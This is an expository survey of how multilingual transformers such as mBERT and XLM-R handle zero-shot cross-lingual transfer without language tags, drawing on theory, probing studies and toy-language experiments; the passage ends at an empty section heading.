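# Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer without language tags: how multilingual transformers tell languages apart, and where transfer fails

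## Multilingual transformers, language tags and zero-shot transfer

A multilingual transformer is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and uses one set of parameters for all of them. After learning a task from examples in one language, it can often do the same task in another, which researchers call zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) give a typical example in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They built the model XLM-R at Facebook AI and trained it on pairs of English sentences, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then tested it on Swahili pairs, without having trained it on any labelled Swahili pairs or adding a tag to the input to identify the language. XLM-R chose the right label for 73.9% of the Swahili pairs, compared with 89.1% of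 the English ones, where guessing would get about a third right.

The Swahili score doesn't show that the model identifies the language from the text and adjusts to it, though that is a natural explanation and may be true. Understanding why requires knowing what input the model receives and what its training rewards.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before text reaches a transformer, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number, its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. These numbers are the "input ids". XLM-R has a single vocabulary of 250,000 tokens for 100 languages. The vocabulary isn't divided by language, so a token that appears in both English and Swahili text has the same number in both.

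The makers of a shared vocabulary have to decide how much of it each language gets. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, the paper that introduced XLM-R's predecessor XLM, let an algorithm learn the word pieces from a mixed sample of all their languages. A language with a share $p_i$ of the sentences entered the sample with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

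When α is 1, the sample keeps the original proportions. Lower values give a larger share to languages with little text, whose words the algorithm would otherwise split into single letters. Lample and Conneau set α to 0.5 for the vocabulary and 0.7 for training. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R with 0.3. Their corpus has about 200 times as many English tokens as Swahili tokens, and if the sentence counts have the same ratio, an α of 0.3 reduces the imbalance to about 5 to 1.

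The model maps each input id to a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 24 in XLM-R. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other positions into each vector. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state, and in XLM-R it has 1,024 numbers.

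German "Gift" (poison) and English "Gift" at the start of a sentence can be the same token, in which case they enter the network as the same vector. The model can then distinguish them only through the neighbouring tokens, from the first layer onwards.

### Two ways to pretrain

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of training, and it needs only raw text. In masked prediction, the training program hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. Lample and Conneau, following BERT, picked 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. XLM-R was also trained by masked prediction. The models behind chatbots are trained by next-token prediction, in which the model estimates the probability of each token given only the tokens before it, $P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots,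 w_{t-1})$.

Training on either objective rewards sensitivity to language. The missing token in a Swahili sentence is almost always Swahili, so a model that spreads probability across 100 languages will score badly. But this sensitivity might consist only of many local associations, in which certain tokens make others more likely, without any general representation that the text is in Swahili.

Neither objective gives the model information about which sentences mean the same thing. Lample and Conneau also tried a third objective that does. They joined a sentence to its translation and masked words in both, so that the model could, for example, use the French sentence to predict a missing English word. Conneau and colleagues left this objective out of XLM-R because they found that longer training on monolingual text did about as well.

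### Fine-tuning and the zero-shot protocol

Pretraining teaches a model to fill gaps in text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a task. For the sentence-pair task, Lample and Conneau put a small linear classifier on top of the hidden state at the first position of the last layer, then trained the classifier and all the parameters beneath it on the English training set. They tested the result, with no further training, on each of the 15 languages of XNLI, the standard collection of such sentence pairs. English is the source language here, and Swahili is one of the target languages. For tasks that label every word, the classifier is applied to each word's hidden state. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned a model this way to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. The model then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although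 its fine-tuning data contained no words in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

The usual explanation for zero-shot transfer is that a sentence and its translation get similar hidden states, so a boundary the classifier learned on English also separates the classes in other languages. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this explanation is most intuitive when fine-tuning trains only the classifier and freezes the pretrained parameters. When fine-tuning updates all parameters, as is now usual, a language-general starting point still helps, but the explanation applies less directly.

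Conneau and colleagues concede that their XNLI evaluation isn't fully zero-shot, because they use labelled development sets in every language to choose which version of the fine-tuned model to report. The effect seems modest. For the older XLM, choosing a separate version for each language gave an average of 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for choosing one version for all. The protocol has hardly changed since. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) still defines zero-shot transfer as training on a source language and testing on a target language without labelled examples.

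That definition doesn't specify whether the target language was in the pretraining data, and the literature uses "unseen" inconsistently. XLM-R's pretraining text contained 275 million tokens of Swahili, so Swahili was an unlabelled language for it, with plenty of text but no task examples. An unseen language, in the strict sense, is missing from the pretraining text as well. Wu and colleagues state that transfer works well provided the model had target-language text in pretraining, but in their own experiments on programming languages they call Go, PHP and Ruby "unseen" because the fine-tuning data lacked them. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) separates the two cases and notes that transfer to languages outside the pretraining set can succeed "with few adjustments". XLM-R could learn to recognise Swahili from its pretraining text, but a model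 has no category for a truly unseen language and could at most treat it as a similar language from its pretraining data.

### Ways of telling a model the language

Many systems supply a language tag, meaning any explicit signal of the language, instead of relying on the text alone. These tags can take very different forms.

XLM's language tag is a vector. *Language Embeddings for Typology and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2021) describes how the model adds this language embedding to the word and position embeddings of every token. The user has to specify the language. *Multi-lingual models*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's Transformers library, shows how to do this for an English-French version of XLM, in which English is 0 and French is 1. Along with the input ids, the user passes a second row of numbers of the same length, which is all zeros for an English sentence. In a model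 with language embeddings, German "Gift" and English "Gift" would have different vectors before the first layer.

X-MOD, a relative of XLM-R by Jonas Pfeiffer and colleagues, has a small module for each language in every layer, and the language tag determines which one runs. For zero-shot transfer, Hugging Face's *X-MOD* documentation describes freezing the language modules and token embeddings and fine-tuning the rest of the model. The German module is then switched on before testing on German, so whoever runs the test has to know that the text is German.

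Translation systems face a different problem, since an English sentence doesn't show that the user wants it in Spanish. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put one artificial token at the front of the input to name the target language. (Their network was recurrent, as the work slightly predates transformers.) They dropped the token when they trained a system that translated only into English, because the target language was always the same. They never tagged the source language, on the grounds that "the model will learn this automatically". They acknowledged that words with the same spelling but different meanings in two source languages could be ambiguous, but found that context settled the meaning in almost all cases. The system therefore needed a tag for the target language but not for the source, a distinction that is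 easy to miss when people discuss "language tags" in general.

Users of today's language models mostly name the language in ordinary words, as in "translate this into Spanish". *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) does this in a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, replacing a technical code for Spanish in Latin script with the word "Spanish" in its prompts. The name is a text version of a language tag. The model processes it with the same vocabulary and layers as the rest of the text, and it helps only if the model has learned what it refers to.

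### Models without tags

The first widely used model to do without tags was multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google trained by masked prediction on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Pires and colleagues, also at Google, note that it has no marker for the input language and no mechanism that pushes translations towards similar representations. XLM-R followed with 100 languages and far more text, taken from the web. Conneau and colleagues kept its design close to XLM but removed the language embeddings. They write that this "allows our model to better deal with code-switching", the mixing of languages within one utterance. A sentence that moves between Hindi and English has no single correct label, and labelling it word by word would be a separate task. Their experiments vary the number of languages, the vocabulary, the sampling and the model size, but they report no run of the same model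 with and without the embeddings, so the benefit for code-switching is more a plausible design rationale than a finding.

| Model | Languages | Layers | Vocabulary | Language tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | 12 | 110,000 | none |
| XLM, 15-language version | 15 | 12 | 95,000 | vector at every position |
| XLM, 100-language version | 100 | 16 | 200,000 | none |
| XLM-R | 100 | 24 | 250,000 | none |

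The third row is easy to misread. According to Hugging Face, the 17-language and 100-language versions of XLM, like XLM-R, need no language embeddings, although people often describe XLM as the tagged model and XLM-R as the untagged one. XLM-R's large lead over the 100-language XLM therefore isn't evidence about tags. XLM-R also trained on more text and for longer.

"Untagged" means only that the model's input has no language labels. Conneau and colleagues used language-identification software to sort the web text into 100 sets by language, then drew training batches from these sets at the rates given above. Most passages XLM-R received were therefore in a single language.

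General-purpose language models have since adopted this design. Llama 3, on which Alastruey and colleagues built their system, has no separate input for the language, and neither does Gemma 3. TranslateGemma, a 2026 translation model for 55 languages, is built on Gemma 3, and *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compares it with similar open systems built on Gemma 2, Mistral and Hunyuan. These Llama and Gemma systems get the language's name from text in the prompt. However, a model given the name of a language may still be unable to write it. When Alastruey and colleagues tested translation from English into 1,560 languages, other models often failed to produce anything resembling languages they could interpret fairly well.

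### "Determine the correct language from the input ids"

According to Hugging Face's *XLM-RoBERTa*, XLM-R does not need a language tensor (the row of language numbers that XLM takes) and "should be able to determine the correct language from the input ids". On its older page about multilingual models, the company wrote that mBERT "should identify the language used in the context". Hugging Face has since used more confident wording in *XLM-RoBERTa-XL*, its current page for a larger version of XLM-R: "It automatically determines the language from the input ids."

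As an instruction to programmers this is fine. It means that they can leave an argument out. As a description of what happens inside the model it runs together three claims:

- the tokens reveal the language;
- the model encodes the language, so that its hidden states carry the information;
- the model uses the language, so that its output depends on that information.

An untagged model's only information about its input comes from the tokens, so it can encode the language only if the tokens reveal it, and it can use the language only if it encodes it. But a model may fail to encode a language that any competent reader could identify from the text, or it may encode the language in every layer without this affecting its answer.

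Whether tokens reveal their language can be studied without examining a model, either by theory or by testing how well a simple classifier identifies the language. A whole web page clearly contains enough text, since Conneau and colleagues were able to sort their corpus by machine, but a single word, name or short phrase that two languages share often does not. Experiments that train the same model with and without a tag also provide evidence, because a tag should add little where the text is already enough to identify the language.

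Encoding is a matter for probes, small classifiers that try to read a property off the hidden states, and for related measurements of how those states are arranged. Pires and colleagues made an early one. They fed 5,000 sentences and their translations to mBERT, with no fine-tuning, and averaged the hidden states of each sentence into one vector per layer. Next they computed the average difference between the German and the English vectors,

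$$\bar{v}_{\mathrm{EN}\to\mathrm{DE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \left(v_{\mathrm{DE}_i} - v_{\mathrm{EN}_i}\right)$$

with *M* the number of pairs. They added this one vector to each English sentence and looked for the nearest German one. In all but the bottom layers it was the correct translation more than half the time. So German sentences sit apart from English ones in mBERT, and by roughly the same displacement whatever the sentence is about. That is good evidence that the hidden states carry the language. It leaves open whether any later step in the network depends on the displacement. Probing has a further weakness here, which is that the input ids themselves already give the language away in most sentences. A probe that succeeds near the bottom of the network may be reading the vocabulary, and finding nothing that the model has worked out.

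To show that a model uses information about language, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether the output changes to match. They can alter the part of a hidden state that carries the language, or copy a hidden state from a run in one language into a run in another. Behaviour on ambiguous text gives weaker evidence. Whether the model uses this information may well depend on the task. To fill a gap, it has to choose a word in the right language, and Pires and colleagues suggest this as a reason why results on their translation test get worse in mBERT's last few layers. The sentence-pair task can be done without knowing the language. A contradiction in Swahili is still a contradiction in English, so a model that gave both versions the same hidden state could label every pair correctly.

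## Theory and artificial languages: what can be learned without language tags

A model that predicts tokens well has to take account of the language, and a short calculation shows why. Let $w$ be the text so far, $x$ the next token and $\ell$ a language. If each passage in the pretraining data is in a single language, then

$$p(x \mid w) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid w)\; p(x \mid w, \ell)$$

The term $p(x \mid w, \ell)$ is the best prediction for a model that has a language tag. Without a tag, the best prediction is an average of these single-language predictions, weighted by how probable each language is given the text. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

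$$p(\ell \mid w) = \frac{p(\ell)\; p(w \mid \ell)}{\sum_{m} p(m)\; p(w \mid m)}$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the share of training passages in language $\ell$. The same equations apply to masked prediction, where $w$ stands for the visible tokens on both sides of the gap.

Training moves a model towards this average. The loss on a token is $-\log q(x \mid w)$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave it, and the expected loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) work out that when the data mix several sources, any network that minimises this loss, whatever its architecture, will tend to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, because the text so far narrows down the source. They list language first among the things a model can narrow down this way, ahead of genre, author and attitude.

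A model that ignored the language of its input would have a much higher loss. Suppose half the data is German and half English, and some German word has probability 0.1 as the next token in German and 0 in English. A model that ignored the language would give it probability 0.05, so its loss on that word would be one bit higher than that of a model given language tags. With 100 equally common languages and no shared words, its loss would be 6.6 bits higher on every token.

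A single token can remove most of this disadvantage. If German and English start out equally likely and a token is 300 times as frequent in German, one occurrence makes the odds 300 to 1 in favor of German, a probability of 300/301. The odds are lower if the language was less likely to begin with. XLM-R drew English and Swahili passages at a ratio of very roughly 5 to 1, so a token 300 times as frequent in Swahili makes the odds only 60 to 1 in favor of Swahili.

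### How much a tag can add

A tag removes whatever uncertainty about the language the text has left, so it can't be worth more than that uncertainty. The expected saving on the next token, in bits, is

$$I(X; L \mid w) = H(L \mid w) - H(L \mid w, X) \;\le\; H(L \mid w)$$

where $L$ is the language, $X$ the next token and $H$ the entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. After the German token in the example,

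$$H = \tfrac{300}{301}\log_2\tfrac{301}{300} + \tfrac{1}{301}\log_2 301 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

The same limit applies to the rest of the passage, since $X$ can stand for all the remaining tokens together. Most of the 0.03 bits comes from the one case in 301 in which the text is English after all. In that case, a tag could save up to 8.2 bits, so a tag that saves almost nothing on average can still matter for an unusual text.

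Before the model has processed any text, the limit for $N$ equally common languages is $\log_2 N$ bits. For 100 languages, this is 6.6 bits, or about 0.013 bits per token over a 500-token passage. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an error bound of the same form, $\log(N)/\tau$, for a predictor that has processed $\tau$ tokens from one of $N$ sources.

The bound also explains why Google's translation system needed a tag only for the target language. The input leaves almost no uncertainty about the source language but gives no information about the target.

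The bound on how much a tag can help depends on the text. A one-word search query or a shared name may barely change the odds of each language. Close relatives such as Danish and Norwegian can stay hard to separate for longer, but the same next word is often likely in both, so knowing the language would help far less than $H(L \mid w)$ allows.

Riechers and colleagues distinguish cases by how fast the uncertainty falls. When two sources use different tokens, as Greek and English do, it disappears as soon as a distinctive token appears. When they use the same tokens but allow different sequences, it lasts until a sequence appears that only one of them allows. When they differ only in how often sequences occur, it shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero. The researchers tested the gradual case on transformers trained on tosses of many differently biased coins, with one coin per sequence.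 As the theory predicts for a large number of coins, the excess uncertainty halved each time the sequence doubled in length. When the models were tested on a fair coin, their loss rose at first, because the first toss makes a biased coin look more likely, and fell only after more tosses.

All of this assumes an ideal predictor. A real model may use the evidence badly, especially in its lower layers or in languages with little text, so a tag could help more than the bound suggests. The bound also applies to prediction loss, not to success at transfer.

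### Traces of the calculation in trained networks

The averaging formula determines the best output, but not how a network computes it. The network could use local associations between tokens or an internal quantity that corresponds to $p(\ell \mid w)$.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that language models learn to infer hidden properties of their text when pretraining documents stay coherent over long stretches. The language of a document fits this condition well, since a web page that begins in Swahili usually ends in Swahili.

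More direct evidence comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a list $\eta$ of probabilities over the hidden states, called a belief state, and updates it after each token $x$:

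$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the hidden state is the language and never changes, this is Bayes' rule again.

For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations using only linear regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs as a control, the regression no longer recovered it. In another process, several belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token and differ only in what they imply for later tokens. The transformer's activations still distinguished these belief states. Distances between activations matched distances between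 belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). By analogy, a multilingual model could continue to represent the language of a text through a phone number, where the next token is the same in English and Swahili.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to ordinary large language models. A linear probe could recover belief states for 40 such processes from the models' hidden states. These processes are much simpler than languages, though, and the probe does not show whether the models use the belief states.

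### A shared world and a missing rotation

Inferring the language doesn't explain transfer. A network could consist of 100 separate monolingual models with a switch that weights their outputs by $p(\ell \mid w)$. This network could reach the lowest possible loss, yet a classifier trained on its English hidden states wouldn't work on Swahili, because nothing in the averaging formula connects what the network learns about the two languages.

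One candidate for the connection is that both languages describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that networks trained on different data and for different objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They support this with an argument about an idealised world made up of a sequence of events, where each kind of data is a one-to-one record of the events. For a certain family of learning methods, training ends with vectors $f(x)$ that satisfy

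$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The left side is the inner product, which measures how similar two vectors are. The right side is a constant plus a measure of how much more often two observations occur near each other than they would by chance. A one-to-one record preserves these frequencies, so the right side is the same for every kind of data. If "dog" and "bark" occur near each other in English exactly as often, relative to chance, as "Hund" and "bellen" do in German, the vectors for "dog" and "bark" are as similar to each other as those for "Hund" and "bellen".

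Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly covers only one-to-one records, and real languages aren't one-to-one records of anything. When they compared language models with vision models, alignment rose as the models improved but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

Transfer can still fail even in the ideal case, because inner products determine vectors only up to a rotation. Rotating all the German vectors together leaves the inner products between them unchanged, but a classifier trained on English depends on particular directions, so it would fail on German.

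Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, show how large this gap can be. They took separately trained monolingual models in nine languages and compared the vectors for translated sentences. A sentence's nearest neighbour in another language's model was its translation 0.2% of the time. After a single rotation, fitted on other translated sentences, this rose to 88.7%.

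They also copied rotated hidden states from the English model into the German one, at the country name in prompts where the model had to give that country's capital. In 85% of cases, this raised the probability of the capital of the country in the English model's prompt, compared with 98% when the copied state came from the German model itself. Without the rotation, the success rate fell below the 50% expected by chance.

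Critics doubt how much convergence there is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. Zhou and colleagues report that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a common similarity score rises with a network's width and depth, and that only agreement between near neighbours remains after correcting for chance. This objection applies less to the translation lookup, because a spurious resemblance would not identify the right translation for sentences that were not used to fit the rotation.

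So two languages can acquire a similar geometry even when they are trained separately. But in zero-shot transfer, the Swahili hidden states reach the classifier without being rotated, so something during multilingual training has to make the languages use the same directions.

### Arithmetic in two languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, looked for that something in a setting small enough to analyse completely. It contains only the numbers 0 to 112, with arithmetic modulo 113, so sums wrap round to 0 after 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on problems in two languages that shared no tokens in either the inputs or the answers.

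Each problem consisted of four tokens in the same language: an operation, two numbers and an equals sign. The operation token therefore works as a language tag, but it is redundant because every other token also identifies the language.

Could a learner work out from correct sums alone which number words correspond? Suppose that someone renames all the numbers in a table of sums, using one renaming, $\sigma$, for the operands and another, $\tau$, for the answers. (The model has separate parameters for input and output tokens, so the two can differ.) The change is undetectable if every equation remains true:

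$$\tau(a + b) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(b) \quad \text{for all } a, b$$

For a prime modulus $p$, every pair $\sigma(x) = kx + \delta$ and $\tau(x) = kx + 2\delta$ with $k \neq 0$ passes this test, because $(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a+b) + 2\delta$.

No other pair does. Setting $b = 0$ gives $\tau(a) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(0)$. Using this to replace $\tau$ in the condition gives

$$\sigma(a+b) + \sigma(0) = \sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$$

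Now let $g(x) = \sigma(x) - \sigma(0)$. Subtracting $2\sigma(0)$ from both sides leaves $g(a+b) = g(a) + g(b)$. Every number is a sum of ones, so $g(x) = x \cdot g(1)$, and $\sigma$ has the form $kx + \delta$ with $k = g(1)$ and $\delta = \sigma(0)$. The factor $k$ can't be zero, because then all numbers would get the same name. With $p - 1$ choices for $k$ and $p$ for $\delta$, there are $p(p-1)$ relabelings, which is 12,656 for $p = 113$.

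For $p = 5$ there are 20. Taking $k = 2$ and $\delta = 1$ gives this one:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name as an operand, 2x + 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| New name as an answer, 2x + 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Modulo 5, the true sum 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true. Someone who learned foreign number words only from sums could attach them to the wrong numbers in 19 ways and never meet a contradiction.

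Other operations leave less freedom. In subtraction the offset cancels, since $(ka + \delta) - (kb + \delta) = k(a - b)$, so the answer zero always keeps its name. The operation "max", which returns the larger of two numbers, allows no renaming at all. The maximum of $a$ and $a$ is $a$, so $\tau$ must equal $\sigma$. The renaming must also keep larger numbers larger, which is possible for the numbers 0 to 112 only if each keeps its name.

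From this analysis, Riemenschneider and Frank hypothesize that relations in a shared world help corresponding things align across languages by ruling out other correspondences. They call this the relational identifiability hypothesis. An example would be a city that is the capital of France, lies on the Seine and is larger than Lyon. Each fact alone leaves several candidates or depends on other unknown words, but few assignments of words to things satisfy thousands of such facts at once.

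They tested the hypothesis by training models on five combinations of operations, including one that paired addition with itself under another name. For each combination, they analysed 20 models that had reached at least 98% accuracy on problems outside the training set. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states in each language and took the cosine between the two averages. The cosine is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated.

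To test transfer, they trained a classifier in one language to detect whether the answer was 0, then tested it in the other language. They did the same for 1 in a separate task. Guessing scores 0.5. They used only the training language to choose which version of the classifier to test, which makes this a stricter zero-shot test than XLM-R's.

| Training | Possible relabelings | Answers with a fixed identity | Cosine, all answers | Cosine, answer 0 | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
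|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| Addition twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 | −0.083 | 0.490 | 0.545 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | −0.008 | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.488 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.521 |
| Addition and max | 1 | all | 0.843 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.772 |

The results follow the algebra closely. Subtraction aligns only zero, and a classifier for zero then transfers while a classifier for one does not. Including max aligns nearly everything. Repeating addition under another name has no such effect, so extra training examples don't explain the alignment. The pattern persists with the transformer frozen and only the classifier trained, so it was there before fine-tuning.

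The models trained only on addition transfer no better than chance, although both languages use the same part of the network. The hidden states for different answers vary mainly along about eight directions, which are almost the same for both languages, with an overlap of 0.944 compared with 0.211 for random directions. When Riemenschneider and Frank removed the directions they had found in one language, accuracy in the other fell by 99 percentage points. But the direction that represents a given answer, such as seven, differs between the languages. Someone who checked only for shared directions would have wrongly concluded that these models were language-neutral.

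As an independent check, the architecture can be changed so that each language uses the same parameters for a number as an input and as an answer. This forces $\sigma$ and $\tau$ to be equal, which removes the offset $\delta$ and fixes zero without any new operation. When the correct answer in one language was zero, the most common prediction from the other language's output vocabulary was that language's own zero in 35 of 40 tests on such models, compared with 1 of 40 without the change.

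The evidence for max is less clear. The researchers needed 72 training runs to get 20 models that met the accuracy threshold, although most of the rejected models missed it narrowly. The overall cosine was 0.843, but it varied widely between models. When the researchers read the answer to a problem in one language through the other language's output tokens, they got the right number only 12.5% of the time, well above the 0.9% expected by chance but far below what full alignment would produce.

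The argument also has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. Fixing the correspondence doesn't force a network to represent corresponding numbers alike, since it could still keep two rotated copies of everything. Relations remove an obstacle, but the pressure to use the same directions probably comes from sharing parameters.

### Othello in several languages

*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) used a richer world, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 by 8 board, and a legal move must trap some of the opponent's pieces in a line. The researchers wrote each game as a sequence of moves and translated it into a randomly chosen artificial language with its own token for each square. An eight-layer transformer then learned to predict a legal next move in the same language. It received no language tag, so it had to infer the language from the move tokens.

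To measure alignment, they trained a probe to reconstruct the board from hidden states in one language and then applied it to another. The probe got about 96% of the squares right in its own language but 53% in the other. That is about what a probe gets in its own language at the very bottom of the network, before the model has computed much about the board. Training on both languages had not produced a common representation of the game. With 20 languages, the model aligned languages within clusters but not across them.

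Anchor tokens, which are the same in both languages, raised probe accuracy to 82% when they covered one square and to 97% when they covered two. Languages that used several tokens per move needed four shared squares to reach that level. Two languages that each shared two tokens with a third, but none with each other, still reached 90%.

Aligning the languages was not enough alone to produce transfer, although the researchers had expected it to be. They pretrained models on games that all began with the same three moves, so that the models had something left to learn, then fine-tuned them on varied games in one language. With eight anchor tokens the languages were well aligned, but fine-tuning in one language made play in the other worse. Transfer occurred only with a common output space, where the model read games in either language but always predicted the next move in one shared set of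 tokens. Training on one language then improved the other just as much for the simplest languages, and somewhat less for languages that spelled moves with several tokens.

### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement about transfer comes mostly from differences between the tasks. Riemenschneider and Frank's model answers yes or no through one classifier for both languages, so the languages already share an output space. In the basic Othello experiment, the model has to answer in the target language's tokens, which fine-tuning never uses as answers. There is no obvious reason why improving the output for one set of tokens would improve it for another.

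XNLI resembles the arithmetic test because its three labels are the same in every language. Alignment may therefore be enough for classification but not for writing. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) examines the same gap in natural languages, using 39 models with different tokenizers.

The conflict over alignment is harder to explain away. Othello has far fewer symmetries than addition. Rotating the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it in either diagonal turns every legal game into another legal game, so a model could match the squares in one language to the rotated or reflected squares in the other. But in the transfer experiment, all pretraining games began with the same three moves, which rules out these alternatives. Alignment was still poor without anchor tokens, so relations that identify every square were evidently not enough to align the languages.

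Network size may matter here. The arithmetic model has one layer and was trained with a strong penalty on large parameters, both of which favor reusing the same computation for both languages. The Othello model has eight layers and wider hidden states, which may leave room for two separate copies of the game. Neither study varied model size, so this is a guess.

The artificial languages in these toy worlds are also more alike than real languages are. Each has fewer than 200 tokens, with an exact counterpart for every number or move. In both studies the languages also share content, since each describes the same problems or a random sample of the same games.

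Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind relaxed this last condition in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025). They trained small transformers on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. Two sets of sentence templates served as the languages, and names, cities and years looked the same in both. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, recall ranged from 40% to 100%, and it was high only in models that had represented a fact similarly in both languages early in training.

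Recall across languages depended on two properties of the data. The first was how much the language reveals about the content. Blum and colleagues added the same number of new facts to a dataset in two ways, either evening out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages or making the imbalance worse. Recall across languages was worst when the imbalance was increased. The second property was how easy the languages are to tell apart. With single characters as tokens, recall was better when both languages used lower case than when one was in capitals.

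This makes the averaging formula look worse, because inferring the language can improve prediction while hindering transfer. Before a model has learned who was born where, knowing that a text is in Spanish is a useful clue that the city is Spanish, so training rewards the model for separating the languages. That separation then makes it harder to share facts between languages, and traces of it remain in the hidden states after the clue stops being useful.

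Real text is skewed in this way, which should make alignment harder than it is in the arithmetic and Othello models. But natural languages also share names, numerals and loanwords, which toy languages lack unless the experimenter adds them.

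## Pretraining experiments that remove shared words, word order or translations

Models usually transfer better from English to Spanish than from English to Hindi, but Spanish both shares more words with English and has a more similar word order, so comparing real languages can't show how much shared words contribute to transfer. To separate such causes, researchers pretrain models that differ in one factor, fine-tune them on the same examples in one language and compare their scores in another. Most of these experiments use only two languages, so a third can't influence the result.

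A lower score after removing shared words, word order or translations is still ambiguous. The removal may have weakened the link between the languages or made the model worse at everything.

### English in an invented script

Pires and colleagues had offered an explanation for transfer in mBERT. They suggested that tokens common to many languages, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the words around them together as well, until whole languages end up close to each other. K, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested this with a design that several later studies borrowed. (K is the first author's full surname.)

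One study trained bilingual versions of BERT on Wikipedia text in English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian. It also used "Fake-English", made by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in the English text. Fake-English has the same grammar, word frequencies and content as English, but shares no characters with the other languages. The model can't undo the shift by arithmetic, because the tokenizer gives each word piece an id unrelated to its Unicode numbers.

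Models trained on Fake-English, which shares no word pieces with the target language, scored almost as well in that language as models trained on real English. This suggests that the transfer does not depend on shared word pieces. The first two columns of this table show XNLI accuracy in the target language for the two sources, and guessing would score about 33%.

| Target language | English as source | Fake-English as source | Fake-English, word order scrambled | Fake-English, target text replaced by random words |
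|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |

Removing all shared word pieces lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In a second task, finding the names of people and places, the score rose slightly for Spanish and Hindi and fell by about 3 points for Russian.

Spanish still scored 11 points higher than Hindi when neither shared any characters with the source language. K and colleagues attribute this gap to "structural similarity", which covers everything about a language except its script, and they concede that the term is vague. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of training text, since the Hindi Wikipedia is smaller than the gigabyte they used for each of the other languages.

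They also paired English with Fake-English. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, this model scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on English, a drop of only 0.5 points even though every token identifies the language. Blum and colleagues found that models transferred facts between toy languages less well when the languages were easier to tell apart. Given the Fake-English result, that effect must depend on the languages differing in more than their symbols.

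Another test shows that a model can transfer well without language-neutral hidden states. When K and colleagues gave the model sentence pairs with the first sentence in Fake-English and the second in Hindi, accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 59.6% when both were in Hindi and 79.3% when both were in Fake-English. If a sentence and its translation had the same hidden states, mixing the languages would not have lowered accuracy. K and colleagues suggest that the model partly decides by matching words between the two sentences, which works only when both are in the same language.

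### Other ways to remove shared words

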